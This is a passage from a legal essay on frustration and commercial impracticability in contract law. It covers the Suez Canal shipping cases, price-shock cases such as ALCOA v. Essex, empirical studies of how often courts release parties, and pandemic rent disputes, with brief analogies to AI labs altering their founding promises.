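American courts heard the same arguments under their broader rule of impracticability. The best-known case came from a charter signed on 2 October 1956, in the middle of the crisis. Transatlantic Financing Corporation agreed to carry wheat for the United States government from a port on the Gulf of Mexico to one in Iran. Its ship, the *Christos*, left Galveston, Texas, on 27 October and was in the Atlantic when the canal closed. Transatlantic asked a Department of Agriculture official for more money. He replied that he expected the company to perform, that he did not think it was owed anything extra, and that it could file a claim. The *Christos* went round the Cape of Good Hope, adding about 3,000 miles to a voyage of 10,000, and arrived on 30 December. Watson (2026), in *Contracts, Cold War, and Foreign Policy*, puts the delay at 18 days. Transatlantic claimed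 $43,972 on top of a price of $305,842.92, or about 14% more.

Wright, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, set out three requirements for release. Something unexpected must have happened. The risk of it must not have been allocated by the agreement or by trade custom. And the event must have made performance commercially impracticable.

Wright found the first requirement met, because the parties had expected the ship to use the canal. The second was harder to decide. The charter named the ports but no route, and the expectation that the ship would use Suez did not show that the government had agreed to bear the risk of the canal's closing. If anything, the circumstances suggested that Transatlantic had accepted that risk, since shipping people knew in October 1956 that the canal might become dangerous. But Wright did not think that foreseeing a risk was the same as agreeing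 to bear it. He wrote that people sometimes leave a known danger out of a contract because they cannot agree on it, and often "simply because they are too busy". He therefore did not decide the case on this point, but he judged the third requirement more strictly because Transatlantic had knowingly signed during a crisis.

Transatlantic could show little beyond the added expense to prove that performance had become impracticable. The wheat could withstand the warmer route, and the ship and crew were fit for it. Shipowners could insure against war at least as easily as the government could, and they were best placed to estimate the cost of a detour. Wright did not rule out that higher cost could make performance impracticable, but he held that a 14% increase was not enough for a company that had accepted some abnormal risk.

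Wright then explained why Transatlantic would have lost even if he had agreed that performance was impracticable. The contract would then have had no legal effect, and the company could have claimed a reasonable price for the entire voyage from Texas to Iran. Instead, it had collected the agreed price and sued only for the extra $43,972. Wright said the company was trying to keep its profit on the contract and make the government pay for the detour. He suspected that the agreed price had favored Transatlantic, and that the company did not want a court to reexamine it.

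Simonds had held it against Davis Contractors that the firm finished the job before making this kind of claim, but Wright did not object when Transatlantic did the same. He thought that requiring people to refuse to perform before they could claim would needlessly disappoint the other side. But he would not let a promisor keep the favourable part of a bargain while claiming that changed circumstances had ended the rest.

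Watson reads the case politically. She thinks the wheat was probably sent under Food for Peace, the programme through which the United States turned surplus crops into influence abroad, and that the ruling suited American foreign policy in Iran. The opinion can fairly be criticised for leaving out nearly all of this background, but her argument is a weak explanation of the result. Iran had received the wheat more than nine years before the appeal, and the only question left was who should pay $43,972. The English judges in *The Eugenia* had no American policy to protect, and they reached the same conclusion about a longer detour.

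### The 1967 closure

The canal closed again in June 1967, when Israel and its neighbours went to war, and *American Trad. & Production Corp. v. Shell Int. Marine Ltd* (Tyler, 1971) was another lawsuit over a Suez closing. Shell had chartered the *Washington Trader* that March to take lubricating oil from Texas to Bombay. She sailed on 15 May. Her owner warned the ship on 29 May of a possible diversion, but she kept heading for the canal until it closed. According to Casebriefsco's *American Trading and Production Corp v Shell Intl Marine Ltd*, a student summary, the contract required delivery but did not specify how the ship should get there, so Shell left the choice of route to the owner.

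American Trading, the shipowner, had better facts than Transatlantic. The price included 85 cents a ton for passage through the Suez Canal, so both sides had the canal in mind when they set it. The ship was also far into her voyage. Wright had said in a footnote that the Cape route might be practicable for a ship still in the Atlantic but impracticable for one that had crossed most of the Mediterranean and would have to go all the way back. The extra cost was larger too. Shell had paid an invoice for $417,327.36, as Studybuddy Pro's *American Trading and Production Corp. v. Shell Intl. Marine Ltd* reports, and the owner claimed another $131,978.44, or just under 32%.

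Judge Tyler dismissed the owner's claim in July 1971, and the appeal court in New York upheld the dismissal in 1972, in an opinion by Judge Mulligan. According to Casebriefs' *American Trading and Production Corp v Shell Intl Marine Ltd*, the rule in the case releases a party only when performance would involve "extreme and unreasonable difficulty, expense, injury or loss", and an increase in cost is not enough by itself.

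### Destination and route

In all the cases where the promisor stayed bound, he had undertaken to get goods to a named place, or to hire a ship for a trip to one. He had expected to use the canal but had not promised to, and the other side had no particular interest in the canal. Ships were also using another route, round the Cape. Wright relied on this when he said that the many rulings requiring ships to go that way showed that merchants generally regarded it as an alternative.

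Whether another route counts as a substitute is partly a matter of common sense. In *Tsakiroglou*, Roskill asked the Law Lords to imagine a contract to carry goods from Port Suez, at one end of the canal, to Alexandria, just beyond the other. If the canal closed, a ship could still get there by sailing round Africa, but nobody would call that the same job. Roskill used the example to show that a route can be physically open without being part of the bargain. The Law Lords did not answer it directly, but their repeated use of the word "reasonable" largely explains the difference. The Cape was a reasonable route for groundnuts going from Sudan to Germany, but it would have been an absurd one for goods going from Port Suez to Alexandria.

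Naming a route in the contract makes a difference, though possibly less than one would expect. Pearson released the owners of the *Massalia* partly because he found that their contract required the ship to use the canal, and his ruling was later overruled. In an American case of 1960, a charter from India allowed the ship to go "via Suez Canal or Cape of Good Hope, or Panama Canal", and the shipowner stayed bound when Suez closed. The cargo owner had refused to accept a clause excusing performance if the canal closed. Wright also cited the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law. Under the Code, if the agreed manner of delivery becomes impracticable and a reasonable substitute is available, the seller must offer the substitute and the buyer must accept it.

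The distinction between destination and route can help us judge AI labs, though not as a matter of law. A lab that changes its legal structure to raise money can say that its mission was the destination and the structure only the route. The Suez cases give this argument some support, because the judges expected sellers and shipowners to find another route when the canal closed. But the judges did so to hold them to the destination, which for a lab would be its mission. The argument also fails if the lab promised the structure itself, as the owners of the *Massalia* were thought to have promised the canal, because changing the structure then departs from the promise.

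### When there is no way round

In 1956 the *Christos* delivered her wheat to Bandar Shapur, a Persian Gulf port that Watson notes was renamed Bandar Imam Khomeini after the Iranian revolution. She could reach it by the Cape because the detour rejoined her normal course in the Indian Ocean and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea passage between the Gulf and the open ocean, was open. The war with Iran closed the strait in 2026. With the strait closed, a ship outside the Gulf cannot deliver to a port inside it at any freight rate, and a ship inside cannot leave.

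In the Suez cases, judges refused release mainly because performance was still possible at a higher cost. That reason does not apply to contracts that name a Gulf port. During the Gulf closure, a shipowner who had promised to load at such a port, or a seller whose goods had to leave from there, was prevented from performing. In *Tsakiroglou* the Law Lords accepted an old definition of shipment as loading goods on a ship "prepared to carry them to their contractual destination". The sellers at Port Sudan could have found such a ship. A seller in a Gulf port might have had goods ready but no ship able to sail, and a clause about events "preventing the shipment" would then cover him, though it did not cover the Port Sudan sellers.

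Many contracts affected by the closure are different. A trader who sold oil for delivery in Rotterdam without specifying its source could buy it elsewhere at a higher price, so his position is similar to that of the groundnut sellers. Some exporters inside the Gulf could send goods overland to a port beyond the strait, but English law is unsettled on whether that would count as the promised performance. In a 1917 case, a seller shipped rubber from the East to New York but sent it across the United States by rail. The Court of Appeal held that the buyers could refuse it because the contract called for carriage by sea. Simonds said in 1961 that the House of Lords might overturn this decision if it reviewed it.

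A blocked voyage may only be delayed. In *The Sea Angel*, Lord Justice Rix found no frustration even though the ship was stuck at Karachi for about 108 days. One of the trial judge's reasons was that the parties could ask a court to release the ship, and a court did order her release in December 2003, about three weeks before the port let her go. That reason would not apply to ships trapped by a war, because there would be no court to apply to. But the likely length of the delay, judged at the time and not with hindsight, would matter as much for them as it did at Karachi.

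Timing and fault would matter too. Anyone who signed a contract for a Gulf voyage after the fighting began would face Wright's stricter test for people who knowingly take on abnormal risks. Charterers who ordered a ship into the Gulf against a war clause would be in the same position as Sovfracht, which could not rely on the ship being trapped to get out of its contract.

No court or arbitral tribunal appears to have published a decision on a Hormuz contract as of early October 2026. This is not surprising, because the Suez disputes took years to resolve. The umpire in the groundnut case gave his award in February 1957, before the canal had reopened, but the Law Lords did not rule until 1961, and the dispute over the wheat on the *Christos* lasted until 1966. Many shipping disputes also go to private arbitration, where the parties may settle without anything becoming public.

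## Can a rise in cost ever be large enough to end a promise?

In *Tsakiroglou & Co Ltd v Noblee Thorl GmbH*, Lord Reid left open whether an "astronomical" rise in freight could have released the groundnut sellers. Lord Hodson came closest to an answer, saying that the sellers were bound unless the Cape route was "so onerous" that it made performance fundamentally different in kind from what they had promised. He therefore accepted that cost could matter, but only if it rose enough to change what the promisor was doing.

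English judges have seldom had to decide whether a rise in cost can be large enough to end a promise. In the nearest case, a water company agreed in 1929 to supply a Staffordshire hospital "at all times hereafter" for seven old pence per thousand gallons. By 1975 the ordinary charge was about 15 times as much, and the company gave six months' notice to end the agreement. The Court of Appeal upheld the notice in 1978. Lord Denning thought the agreement had stopped binding the company because circumstances had changed so completely. The other two judges avoided the question by reading "at all times hereafter" to mean until one side gave reasonable notice.

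### The American rule on extreme cost

American law accepts a rise in cost as an excuse, at least in principle. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, protects a seller who delivers late or not at all if performance has become "impracticable" because of "a contingency the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract. The Code defines neither term, which is why the law professor Walt calls the doctrine "easy to state and difficult to apply."

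In comment 4 of the official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the statute, the drafters wrote that "increased cost alone does not excuse performance" unless an unforeseen contingency caused the rise and altered "the essential nature of the performance". A rise or collapse in the market is no excuse either, because people make fixed-price contracts to cover that risk. But the drafters thought a severe shortage of materials could count if a war, an embargo, a crop failure or something similar caused it, even if the shortage led only to a "marked increase in cost" and did not stop the seller altogether.

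Two sellers facing the same higher price can therefore be treated differently. If the price of flour doubles because more people want bread, a miller who promised flour at the old price must deliver it. If it doubles because an embargo has cut off most of the wheat, he may be excused, but only if he can show that he took proper care to secure his supply. Even if excused, he must deliver whatever he still can and share it fairly among his customers.

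The Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies the same idea beyond sales. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published this summary of American contract law in 1981. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Section 261 ends a party's duty to perform if, through no fault of their own, performance becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. According to the comment on cost, "extreme and unreasonable" expense can make performance impracticable. Higher wages, material prices or building costs do not, "unless well beyond the normal range".

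"Well beyond" is vague, and neither text contains a percentage. "Range" is more useful because it points a judge to the increases the parties would have regarded as ordinary when they signed. A 30% rise may be far outside that range in one trade and ordinary in another.

### Gravel below the water line

The classic American case in which cost released a party from a promise involved a bridge in southern California. According to Casebriefs' *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard*, the builders agreed to take the gravel and earth they needed from Mineral Park's land in the Arroyo Seco, a dry river valley in South Pasadena. They were expected to need 114,000 cubic yards. The price was five cents a yard for the first 80,000 yards, nothing for the next 10,000 and five cents for the rest. The builders took 50,131 yards, paid $900 and bought the remainder elsewhere, and Mineral Park sued.

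The builders had taken all the gravel above the water level. To get the rest, they would have had to raise it with a steam dredger and then dry it, at ten or twelve times the usual cost per yard. In 1916 the California Supreme Court held that they did not have to take it, though they still owed for the gravel they had used.

The California judges said a thing is impracticable when it can be done only "at an excessive and unreasonable cost". They added that extra expense, or even a loss, would not have excused the builders, but this difference in cost was so great that the situation was no different from "a total absence of earth and gravel". The New York Supreme Court, a trial court, later quoted their reasoning in *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974).

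This reasoning is close to *Taylor v. Caldwell*, in which the music hall burned down. The California court treated the wet gravel as if it did not exist and released the builders because the subject of the contract had run out. The gravel case is hard to use as a precedent for ending a promise when prices rise, because no price had risen. The obstacle was physical, and the water was already there when the parties signed.

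### The price shocks of the 1970s

When inflation and the oil crisis raised costs, many sellers with long-term contracts asked American courts to release them under the new rule, and nearly all failed. Judge Teitelbaum, a federal judge in Pittsburgh, reviewed the main cases in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980) because he had to decide whether to follow them.

In 1972 Union Carbide agreed to sell ethanol, an industrial alcohol, to Publicker Industries for three years. A formula let the price follow the cost of raw materials, up to a ceiling. Union Carbide's cost rose from 21.2 cents a gallon in 1973 to 37.2 cents in mid-1974, while the ceiling held the price at 26.5 cents. The company expected to lose $5.8 million. The court thought the ceiling showed that the parties had deliberately left the risk of a large increase with the seller. It also thought that rises in the oil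 price in 1971 had given plenty of warning. It remarked that it knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100% had excused a seller.

In that remark, the court was describing the cases it knew, and it did not say that a doubling of cost would be enough to end a promise.

The dispute in *Maple Farms* was much smaller. A dairy had promised a school district milk at a fixed price for the 1973–74 school year, and the price of raw milk rose 23% between June and December. The dairy's total cost per half-pint was then 10.4% above the contract price, and its loss was $7,350.55. The court said there was "no precise point" at which a rise in cost makes performance impracticable. It accepted that a rise could conceivably be large enough, but held that this one was not. Milk prices had been going up for three years, and the school district had wanted a fixed price to protect itself against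 further rises.

Gulf Oil's case against Eastern Air Lines failed partly because Gulf could not show what its fuel cost to produce. Gulf had agreed to supply jet fuel until January 1977 at a price linked to the posted price of a domestic crude oil. Federal price controls then regulated "old" domestic oil but not "new" oil, and the trade journal named in the contract published only the regulated price. Gulf's price therefore stayed tied to a cheap benchmark while the price of imported oil rose sharply. But Gulf's accounts included profits that one part of the company had charged another. The judge could not tell "how much it costs Gulf to produce a gallon of jet fuel", or whether Gulf was losing money, and he ordered it to keep supplying Eastern.

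Other sellers had better records and still lost. Lawyers usually cite *Iowa Electric v. Atlas*, a 1978 dispute over uranium, for the ruling that a cost increase of about 52% did not excuse the seller, although an appeals court later set the judgment aside for reasons unrelated to cost. LexPlug's *Louisiana Power & Light Co. v. Allegheny Ludlum Industries, Inc. Case Brief* describes a steelmaker whose costs had risen 38%. The steelmaker expected to lose $428,500 on a contract worth $1.1 million, but the court held it to the contract, and the division that made the goods would still have been profitable that year.

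### An aluminium contract rewritten

Teitelbaum's own case involved a bigger loss. In December 1967 ALCOA agreed to turn alumina powder into molten aluminium for Essex, a wire manufacturer. The contract ran to the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. ALCOA initially charged 15 cents a pound. Three cents of that covered non-labour production costs and followed a government index of wholesale industrial prices. ALCOA had designed the formula with the economist Alan Greenspan, and both companies had checked the index against past records.

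ALCOA aimed to make a profit of about four cents a pound. The judge found that both sides expected this to vary between roughly one and seven cents as the index and ALCOA's actual costs diverged. The arrangement worked until 1973, when oil prices and new pollution controls pushed up the cost of electricity, the largest non-labour cost of smelting. By 1978 ALCOA's non-labour costs were 5.7 times their 1967 level, while the index had only doubled. ALCOA lost $8.6 million that year, even though Essex was paying a temporary surcharge. Essex resold some of the metal for 73 cents a pound after buying it for about 36.

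Essex had a good answer. ALCOA had still made $9 million on the contract overall, because the early years had been so profitable. Essex had also insisted on a price ceiling of 65% of a published aluminium price. ALCOA could have asked for a floor but did not, so Essex argued that ALCOA had accepted the risk.

Teitelbaum replied that accepting some uncertainty does not mean accepting unlimited risk. The parties had knowingly accepted variation within a range, and they left out a floor because they thought a result below one cent was too unlikely to negotiate over. Assuming future costs would resemble present ones, he estimated that ALCOA would lose more than $60 million over the life of the contract and Essex would gain the same amount.

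He granted relief mainly because both companies had wrongly believed the index was suitable, which he classed as a mistake about an existing fact. He then held that ALCOA would also have succeeded on impracticability and on frustration of purpose. The frustration holding is surprising because the purpose he thought had failed was simply making money. Nearly every losing contract frustrates that purpose, so his reasoning would release almost anyone with a losing contract if he had not also required a very severe loss.

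The remedy was even more unusual. Ending the contract would have let ALCOA sell at the high market price, so Teitelbaum kept the contract in force and changed the price. Essex would pay whatever gave ALCOA a profit of one cent a pound, or the original formula price if that was higher, but never more than the ceiling. Comment 6 of the Code offers some support for this, since it recommends adjustment when neither "excuse" nor "no excuse" would be sensible or just.

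ALCOA and Essex settled before an appeals court could rule, and few judges have followed the decision. A later chapter on gas contracts, excerpted with an online copy of the U.S. District Court's *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* (1980), describes it as the only significant case to grant relief under the Code's section 2-615. That section covers sales of goods, and the companies had written their contract as one for services, so the description overstates the decision's authority. The four later decisions excerpted with the same copy cite it on mistake, choice of law and remedies. John Dawson, a Harvard contracts scholar, objected in 1984 that judges have no special ability to write new bargains for businesses that have failed to agree on one.

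The reasoning about a range is better than the decision's reputation suggests, but Teitelbaum applied it generously. The escalator clause in *Davis Contractors* counted against the builder, and the ceiling in *Publicker* counted against the seller. ALCOA's contract had three indices and a ceiling, but Teitelbaum drew the opposite conclusion. He could point out that Publicker's contract came after the first oil price rise and ALCOA's before it, which is a real difference in what the parties could foresee. Even so, a different judge could easily have found that companies so careful about risk meant ALCOA to bear this one.

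### "I cannot do it"

All these promisors could pay for performance but argued that it would cost too much. A promisor who has run out of money, or cannot borrow enough, is making a different claim, and courts are less sympathetic to it.

The Restatement's comments on section 261 distinguish between "the thing cannot be done" and "I cannot do it". If nobody could perform, the promisor may have an excuse. If others could perform but he lacks the means, he ordinarily has no excuse, because a promisor generally takes the risk that he will be unable to keep his promise. The comments add that the parties' continuing financial health is not ordinarily a basic assumption of a contract, so losing it does not ordinarily release a party.

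New York's highest court applied a strict version of this rule in 1968. The company that ran the Savoy Hilton hotel had agreed to use a nearby garage for its guests' cars for five years. It closed the hotel after heavy losses and argued that it could no longer perform. The court held that financial difficulty is no excuse, even if it amounts to insolvency. *Maple Farms* cites the case for the rule that economic hardship alone does not excuse performance, and adds that this holds even when government action caused the extra expense.

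Shelbourne Development Group started building a Chicago skyscraper in 2007 with its own funds and an initial loan from Bank of America. It had to prove by 1 November 2008 that it had obtained a construction loan. Although it had sold 30% of the building, lenders were not lending in the financial crisis. It asked the court to excuse it temporarily because of an "unforeseeable and unprecedented" downturn, but the court ruled for the bank.

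Shelbourne's argument was better than the hotel's because the credit crisis hit every developer at once. If no one could have borrowed the money, its problem would have been close to "the thing cannot be done". But a lender's refusal usually reflects its view of the borrower or the project at the price offered. The bank had also asked for proof of financing because financing might not come. If Shelbourne's failure to get it were an excuse, the condition would not have protected the bank when it needed protection.

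A more general reason for the rule is that a promisor who is short of money has usually made promises to several people, and releasing him from one contract helps him at the expense of the other party to it. Bankruptcy law deals with that problem by looking at all his debts together. Arthur Corbin, whose treatise Teitelbaum quoted, also treated bankruptcy separately, writing that courts "outside of the bankruptcy court" should release people for changes in value only when the change is very great.

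An organisation that says it cannot raise enough capital without altering its promises is still bound by them, unless it can show that nobody who had made the same promises could have raised the capital. Applying this test to an AI lab is a matter of judgement, not law.

### Who could have insured against it?

Judges often discuss what the parties assumed, but an assumption is hard to prove, especially when neither side thought about the event. In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977), the law professor Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued instead that if a contract does not allocate a risk, a court should put it on the party who could have dealt with it more cheaply. Sensible parties would have agreed to this, and if courts do it for them, they need not spend money negotiating over every remote possibility.

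A party can be better placed to bear a risk because it can prevent the event at reasonable cost. If neither side could do so, one may still be the cheaper insurer, because it can better estimate the event's likelihood and cost, or because it can buy a policy or spread the loss over many similar contracts. The promisor must perform or pay damages if it is the better bearer of the risk, and should be released from the promise if the other side is.

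The theory explains some established rules well. Under the Code's comment 9, a farmer who has contracted to sell the crop from particular land may have an excuse if the crop fails. He can do little about the weather and has only his own fields, whereas a grain dealer can buy from farms in several regions. The theory also fits the Suez shipowners, since Judge Wright had already noted that they could insure against war and allow for a detour in their price.

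Posner became a federal appeals judge and decided such a case in 1986. An Indiana electricity company had agreed in 1978 to buy 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years, at a price that started at $24 a ton and had risen to $44 by 1985. By then the company could buy electricity for less than it cost to generate it from that coal. Posner refused to release the company from the contract. He reasoned that a fixed price with only upward adjustments explicitly puts the risk of a falling market on the buyer, and that the doctrines of excuse do not apply once a contract has assigned the risk.

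On this approach, ALCOA should probably have lost. It ran the plant, bought the electricity, knew its own costs and had drafted the formula, while Essex could do nothing about ALCOA's power bill. The best counterargument is that Essex could easily absorb a higher price because its metal had become very valuable. But the theory depends on who was better placed beforehand, not on how events turned out.

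The main criticism of the test is that it often gives no clear answer. One party may be better at estimating the chance of an event and the other at estimating the damage, or one may be able to reduce the risk and the other to spread it. A judge has to weigh these advantages years later, using evidence the litigants chose. Gergen lists economic criticism of the doctrine by Douglas Baird, Alan Sykes and Michelle White. Sykes argued in 1990 that releasing a promisor is efficient only under fairly narrow conditions, which courts can seldom verify. If he is right, courts should enforce the contract and let businesses write their own exceptions, which is close to the rule in *Paradine v. Jane*.

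The criticism is strongest when both sides are large companies with insurers and lawyers. It is weaker when one side is clearly better placed to bear the risk, as the Suez shipowners were. Posner and Rosenfield's question is also useful without an exact answer, because the promisor has to explain why somebody else should pay for a risk that he understood better.

### The figures side by side

The table lists the cases roughly by the size of the increase. The percentages do not all measure the same thing, so each row includes the basis of comparison.

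| Case | Increase | What it measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Maple Farms* (1974) | 10% | Cost of milk over contract price | Bound |
| *Transatlantic* (1966) | 14% | Extra cost of the Cape route over contract price | Bound |
| *Tsakiroglou* (1961) | 15% | Extra freight over price of the nuts (freight itself rose 100%) | Bound |
| *Davis Contractors* (1956) | 22% | Builder's spending over what the council paid | Bound |
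| *American Trading* (1972) | 32% | Extra cost claimed over price paid | Bound |
| *Louisiana Power & Light* (1981) | 38% | Seller's production costs | Bound |
| *Massalia* charter (1960) | 46% | Cost of carrying the ore | Released, later overruled |
| *Iowa Electric* (1978) | about 52% | Seller's costs | Bound, judgment set aside on other grounds |
| *Publicker* (1975) | 75% | Seller's cost per gallon (40% over the ceiling price) | Bound |
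| *Eastern Air Lines* (1975) | Not proved | Seller could not show its own costs | Bound |
| *ALCOA* (1980) | 474% | Non-labour production costs, 1967 to 1978 | Price rewritten, then settled |
| *Mineral Park* (1916) | 10 to 12 times the usual cost | Digging gravel below the water | Released from the remainder |
| Staffordshire water (1978) | about 15 times | Ordinary charge over contract price | Ended on notice, majority not relying on frustration |

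Almost every promisor below 100% lost, and every one far above it obtained some relief. The table has no case between 75% and 474%, however, so it cannot show where a threshold would lie. The three promisors at the bottom of the table also had grounds other than the size of the increase. The builders in California had run out of gravel they could reach. ALCOA convinced a judge that both sides had agreed on a range of outcomes. The water company had an agreement with no end date.

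The choice of baseline can greatly change the percentage, as the two figures for *Tsakiroglou* show. ALCOA's 474% applies to costs that its formula had covered with three of the original 15 cents. Even the modest figure in *Transatlantic* varies. Teitelbaum gave it as twelve per cent, apparently because he divided the extra cost by a total that included the detour. A promisor seeking release will choose the component that rose most, while the other side will prefer the whole contract or the promisor's entire business. The whole contract is usually the best baseline, since that is what the parties exchanged.

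Teitelbaum also relied on the absolute size of ALCOA's loss, which he noted was more than a thousand times the shipowner's in *Transatlantic*. This is weak evidence, because big companies sign big contracts, and a loss that would ruin a small shipping company may be a bad quarter for an aluminium producer. If courts looked only at the dollar amount, large firms could escape their promises more easily than small ones.

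An extreme ratio of actual to planned cost helps show what the parties agreed to. It is easy to believe that a builder accepted the risk of spending 20% more than he planned, and much harder to believe that he accepted the risk of spending twelve times as much. But the ratio doesn't help if the promise plainly covers the risk at any size. Teitelbaum retells an English case about a man who took out a life insurance policy in 1887, payable in German marks. The premiums were worth £2,377. He died in 1922, during the German inflation, and by the time of the dispute the 60,000 marks due were worth less than an English penny. The court held that the insurer owed 60,000 marks and nothing more, although the judges urged it to pay something as a moral obligation. The contract survived the collapse of the currency because it was a promise to pay marks.

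A cost ratio also needs a starting figure. An organisation that promises to pursue a mission names no price, so the only starting figure is its own cost forecast at the time. The Law Lords in *Davis* would have given that forecast little weight.

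## How often do courts release a party because circumstances changed?

Lawyers usually say that courts rarely release a party because circumstances changed. In the United States, Camero's *Mission Impracticable* (2015) found that judges almost always refuse to excuse a party for impracticability. It cites a 1974 article that found only five decisions relying on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code. That count is hard to interpret because the Code dates only from 1950 and the states took years to adopt it, so few sellers had had a chance to use the section by 1974. The count also doesn't show how many sellers had tried to use it.

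### Counting the judgments

An Indian study, *Force Majeure, Frustration and Impossibility*, does include failed claims. Two lawyers, Shetty and Budihal, examined 690 decisions of India's Supreme Court and six of its High Courts and kept 177 for analysis. According to their summary, published under the same title on the legal news site Bar and Bench, judges allowed the claim in 68 of the 177 (38%). The rate was 41% in the Supreme Court (11 of 27), 51% in the Delhi High Court (22 of 43) and 20% in the Bombay High Court (4 of 20). With so few cases in each court, the gap between Delhi and Bombay may reflect differences in the disputes more than in the judges.

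A 38% success rate is too high to call "rare", but the study combines frustration claims with claims under force majeure clauses, which are often easier to win. The rate for frustration alone is probably lower.

The 68 successful claims are grouped by reason, and the groups add up to 71, presumably because a few cases fit more than one. Of those 71, 47 involved an act of the state: a government order (15), a permit or regulatory clearance (13), a change in the law (12) or a court order (7). Another six were acts of God, two were foreign events, and 16 fell into a residual group called "disturbances in contract". No group covers higher cost, so any claim that won on cost alone is probably in the residual group.

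The evidence for American courts is looser. John Dawson, the critic of the *ALCOA* ruling, feared that other judges would start rewriting contracts too. *A Footnote for Jack Dawson* (White and Peters, 2002) looked at the next twenty years of cases and found none that followed *ALCOA*. The closest was a 1998 dispute over a hospital's discount formula, which depended on official rates that New Jersey had abolished. The judge cited *ALCOA* with approval, but White and Peters think he was only filling the gap left when the formula stopped working.

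When federal price controls on gas ended, pipeline companies signed long "take-or-pay" contracts, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes the gas. Prices then fell, and regulators released the pipelines' own customers from their contracts. Many disputes went to court, and almost every court held the pipelines to their contracts. The pipelines that escaped had force majeure clauses. Columbia Gas went into bankruptcy to get out of more than 4,000 contracts. White and Peters also cite a car-parts supplier that lost in court even though performing its contract would have bankrupted it.

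They admit that they did not have time to read the cases more extensively, so their impression that judges were getting stricter is weak evidence. Their failure to find a successor to *ALCOA* is stronger evidence, because a judge who rewrote a price in the same way would almost certainly have cited *ALCOA*.

Judges elsewhere have been less strict. White and Peters retell Dawson's account of more than 300,000 Germans who had paid in advance for Volkswagens before the Second World War, at a contract price of 990 marks. Bombing wrecked most of the factory, and the Russians seized the remaining money. By the time the buyers sued, a car cost 4,400 marks. Germany's high court agreed that the foundations of the contracts had been destroyed, but it told the lower court to work out a new price rather than end the contracts. Revising contracts became an ordinary remedy in Germany, a practice Dawson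 deplored. The finding that courts rarely release a party therefore applies to common-law courts, and reflects how they choose to treat contracts.

Benoliel's *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (2020) has a much larger sample, but of contracts rather than judgments, so it does not show how often courts release a party. Benoliel examined 1,926 commercial contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, to see whether their terms gave each risk to the party better placed to bear it, as Posner and Rosenfield recommended. Most did not. This weakens the claim that judges who apply Posner and Rosenfield's theory give businesses the terms they would have written themselves, though companies large enough to file with the Commission may not be typical.

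### What the counts miss

Court success rates leave out parties who settle. For example, Pillsbury's *Tour de Force*, a law firm's list of pandemic lawsuits, includes a plaintiff who sued on 27 April 2020, relying on a force majeure clause, and dropped the case on 13 July after a settlement. No court recorded a win for the plaintiff, even if the other side made concessions.

Many more people never sued. *Excuse 2.0* (Givati, Kaplan and Listokin, 2024) reports that new contract cases in the courts of 24 American states fell by about 39% in 2020, although one might have expected a sharp rise. Almost half the retailers in one survey had obtained rent reductions. Givati, Kaplan and Listokin think the vagueness of the law helped parties settle. If a judge's decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, they argue, landlord and tenant both do better by splitting the loss. A landlord will also offer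 more to a tenant who is close to bankruptcy and has little to lose by fighting.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. All kinds of civil litigation fell that year, though contract cases fell further. Even a landlord who is certain to win in court has good reason to reduce the rent, since he may not find another tenant for a shop on an empty street. The paper says that many contracts would have been renegotiated anyway.

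Weak claims distort the rate in the other direction. Frustration is easy to add to a defence, and a tenant who owes rent and has no better answer will plead it along with everything else. Settlement also distorts the rate, because parties tend to settle when both can see who would win, leaving a disproportionate share of doubtful cases to reach judgment. A strict rule and a lenient rule could then produce similar success rates, which makes India's 38% limited evidence of how strict its rule is.

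Camero thinks courts also release fewer parties because of how judges frame the question. The Code's first comment refers to "unforeseen" circumstances, but many judges ask whether the event was foreseeable, and almost everything seems foreseeable once it has happened. She cites experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a historical episode had ended consistently rated that ending as more likely than did people who didn't know. Her criticism is persuasive for the oil-crisis cases, where judges pointed to years of trouble in the market. It explains less about the pandemic cases, where most of the reported refusals depended on the contract's terms.

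### Rent for a closed cinema

The pandemic is the best recent test because governments closed businesses that had done nothing wrong, and almost nobody had planned for it. In the High Court case *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd & Ors v Cine-UK Ltd* (2021), landlords claimed rent from Cineworld, Mecca Bingo and Sports Direct. Legislation had closed the businesses from March to July 2020 and again from that December, according to Lloyd's Insurance Law Reporter's *Bank of New York Mellon (International) Ltd and Others v Cine-UK Ltd*. The tenants argued, among other things, that the court should imply terms excusing them and that the closures had "temporarily frustrated" the leases. Taylor Wessing's *Rent arrears* (2021) reports that every defence failed. The landlords won by summary judgment, which means without a trial.

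These tenants wanted to keep their premises without paying some of the rent, which was not possible under frustration. Their closures also lasted a few months in leases of many years, shorter than the closure in *National Carriers*, where the court had not released the tenant either.

The cinema operators appealed, and in July 2022 the Court of Appeal dismissed their appeals, along with those in a similar case about the London Trocadero. *What does Covid-19 teach us about English contract law?* (Mitchell, 2024) explains the reasoning in the Trocadero case. The lease suspended the rent if an insured risk damaged the building, and a pandemic was not an insured risk. The tenants also argued that both sides had intended the premises for a cinema, so the basis for the rent had failed. But the landlord had never promised that the tenants could use the premises as a cinema, and the court held that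 the tenants bore that risk.

Other English businesses also lost. An airline that could not fly still owed rent on its aircraft, under a lease drafted to apply in "almost any conceivable circumstances". A broadcaster with a clause about "fundamental change" to the Premier League's format could not reduce its fee when the matches moved to empty stadiums. In 2022 Parliament set up an arbitration scheme for rent arrears. Arbitrators could write debts off, but Mitchell reports that they have generally awarded landlords the full amount and let tenants pay in instalments. She thinks this strictness discouraged the compromises the government was asking for, because a party who expects to win has no reason to give way. Givati's theory depends on the outcome being uncertain, but by 2021 English landlords could be fairly confident of winning.

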